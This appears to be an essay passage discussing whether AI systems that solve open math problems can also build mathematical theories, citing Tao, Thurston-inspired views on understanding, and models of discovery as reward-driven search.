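Several mathematicians think problem-solving is not the most important part of their subject. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Fields Medalist Terence Tao warned that AI could turn a shortage of proofs into an overload. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Tao thinks the mathematical community would still have to decide which results matter, how to present them, and what research should aim for.

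Collas goes further, building on Thurston's view that mathematicians produce understanding. He calls theorems the "residue" of the work and human understanding its product. He wrote in August that no AI system yet chose which definitions to make or which objects deserve names. But he concedes that nothing known prevents a system from doing so, and he leaves open whether a machine could have an understanding of its own. His distinction between theorems and understanding therefore doesn't rule out machines building theories. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the distinction, since computers verified the proof before anyone could explain it.

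In June, a comment in *Nature* described deciding which questions are worth asking as one of the most distinctly human acts in research. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, wrote that no AI had invented the radically new concepts that the deepest advances often need. They attributed AI's lack of taste to its limited access to the context in which questions arise, which is a limitation of current systems rather than a difference in kind. Results from August to November, after they wrote, weaken any claim that AI can't solve central problems, but they don't settle whether it can invent radically new concepts.

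The opposing view is that building a theory is also a search, only longer and with a less precise measure of success. Barkeshli and colleagues model discovery this way, with an agent that changes a growing body of definitions, conjectures and theorems as it tries to maximize its expected future reward. They expect a successful agent to select a few of its proposals as discoveries, give reasons, produce a research program, and keep making discoveries as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge.

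Gangloff's results give this view some support by showing that part of the vague score can be learned. New concepts also change the score, which is a harder problem. Before Bolyai and Lobachevsky, a theorem about triangles whose angles add up to less than 180 degrees counted as a step toward a contradiction, but afterward it was a result in a new geometry. A search that optimized the old score would have discarded the theorem, as Saccheri did, so a system that builds theories has to be able to revise how it scores results.

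Search could still include theory building, since a program can revise its score as well as its candidates. But the program then needs some basis for deciding that the new score is better, and the benefits of the change may take decades to appear. Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on mathematics published before, say, 1950. They could then ask it which concepts to develop and compare its choices with what mathematicians went on to use. The model would have to be trained from scratch, because existing models' training data includes later mathematics.
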